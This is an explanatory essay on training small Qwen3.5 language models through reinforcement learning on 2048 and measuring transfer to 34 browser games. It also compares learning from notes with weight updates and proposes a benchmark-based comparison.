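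If language models play badly because they have little experience playing games, some training on games should help. *What Makes a Good Move?*, from November 2026, tested this with small open Qwen3.5 models practising only 2048. A frozen copy of the model first played and wrote itself a page of advice. It then played again with that advice, and the system saved as many as 1,024 different positions.

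At each position, the system tried all four moves. After each move, it let the frozen model play on for up to ten decisions in total, repeated this four times and averaged the points gained. In one position, moving left and moving right both scored 24 points immediately, but after ten decisions the average gain was 67 for left and 144 for right. The system converted the averages into rewards, with 1 for the best move and 0 for the worst. Left received 0.33. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the weights to favour moves with high rewards.

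The team tested the result on 170 tasks in 34 browser games. The games paused for each decision. The models saw screenshots but also had the rules and a list of actions. Progress is the average share of each task that the model completed.

| Model | Progress before | Progress after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 13.3% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 11.3% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.8% | 41.8% |

The 9B model matched Gemini 3 Flash (41.9%) and scored slightly above GPT-5.2 (40.6%), although novice human players reached 64.1%. Surprisingly, practice in a number puzzle helped with *Super Mario Bros.* The models probably learned general habits more than tactics. An untrained model often repeats a move that does nothing. In one example, the trained 2B model detected that moving down had left the board unchanged and moved right instead. Training also gave no reward for replies the harness couldn't read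 as a valid action, so some of the improvement may come from formatting alone. The 4B model started with a lower score than the smaller 2B model, which fits this explanation.

The experiment also gives limited evidence that advice can improve play without weight updates. With the page of advice, the frozen 2B model got further in 2048. The average score of the saved positions rose from 186.6 to 280.2, and the share with at least 500 points rose from 1.3% to 19.4%. But the experiment used the advice only to collect better training positions. It didn't test whether a model with notes and fixed weights could match the trained one across the 34 games, so it can't show which method improves play more.

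The two methods can at least be compared by how much play they need.

| Example | What changes | Experience used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameVerse | Text in the instructions | A failed attempt and an expert video | 1.0 to 6.5 points out of 100 |
| EBR-bench, Opus 5.5 | Notes and summaries | Eight practice games, or 16 to 32 hours for a person | Five more objectives out of 21, in one setting |
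| Qwen3.5 on 2048 | Weights of a pretrained model | Up to about 174,000 decisions | 13 to 29 points of progress across 34 games |
| Amber Eye on *Slay the Spire* | Weights, from almost nothing | About 13.8 million games | 90 wins in 100 games |

The 174,000 decisions consist of 10,000 for collecting positions and up to $1{,}024 \times 4 \times 4 \times 10 = 163{,}840$ for comparing moves. A person making one move a second would need about 48 hours. That is modest for reinforcement learning, but the method depends on restoring the game to an exact position 16 times and reading the score from the game's data. A player with only a screen and a controller can't do either. In most games, that player gets only one piece of evidence from a lost life or a missed turn, because they can't rerun it.

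Amber Eye, by contrast, learned without a pretrained model and needed a great deal of practice. 8e9f explains in *Amber Eye* that the program started with almost no knowledge of the game and trained for about a month on a desktop computer. At 20 minutes a game, a person would need more than 500 years to play as many games as it did in training. Amber Eye became very strong at a high difficulty, as the game-trained Atari agents did in their games, but its skill applies to only one game.

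Learning through notes takes far less play than changing the weights. The model's training already covers language, maps and cause and effect, so the notes need to add only what is new. Notes are also easy to read and correct, but they can be wrong, and advice from one game may hurt play in the next. Changing the weights takes more play at first, but the 2048 result suggests that some of the improvement carries over to games the model hasn't practised.

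A fair comparison of note-taking and retraining would give both methods the same screen and the same amount of play. The GameBoyWorlds benchmark by Ashok and colleagues would suit this. For each of five game series, it lets an agent explore one game with no time limit, rewards, demonstrations or documentation, then tests it on a different game from the series. An experimenter could give one copy of a model a notebook and retrain another on the same hours of play, then compare their performance in the second game.
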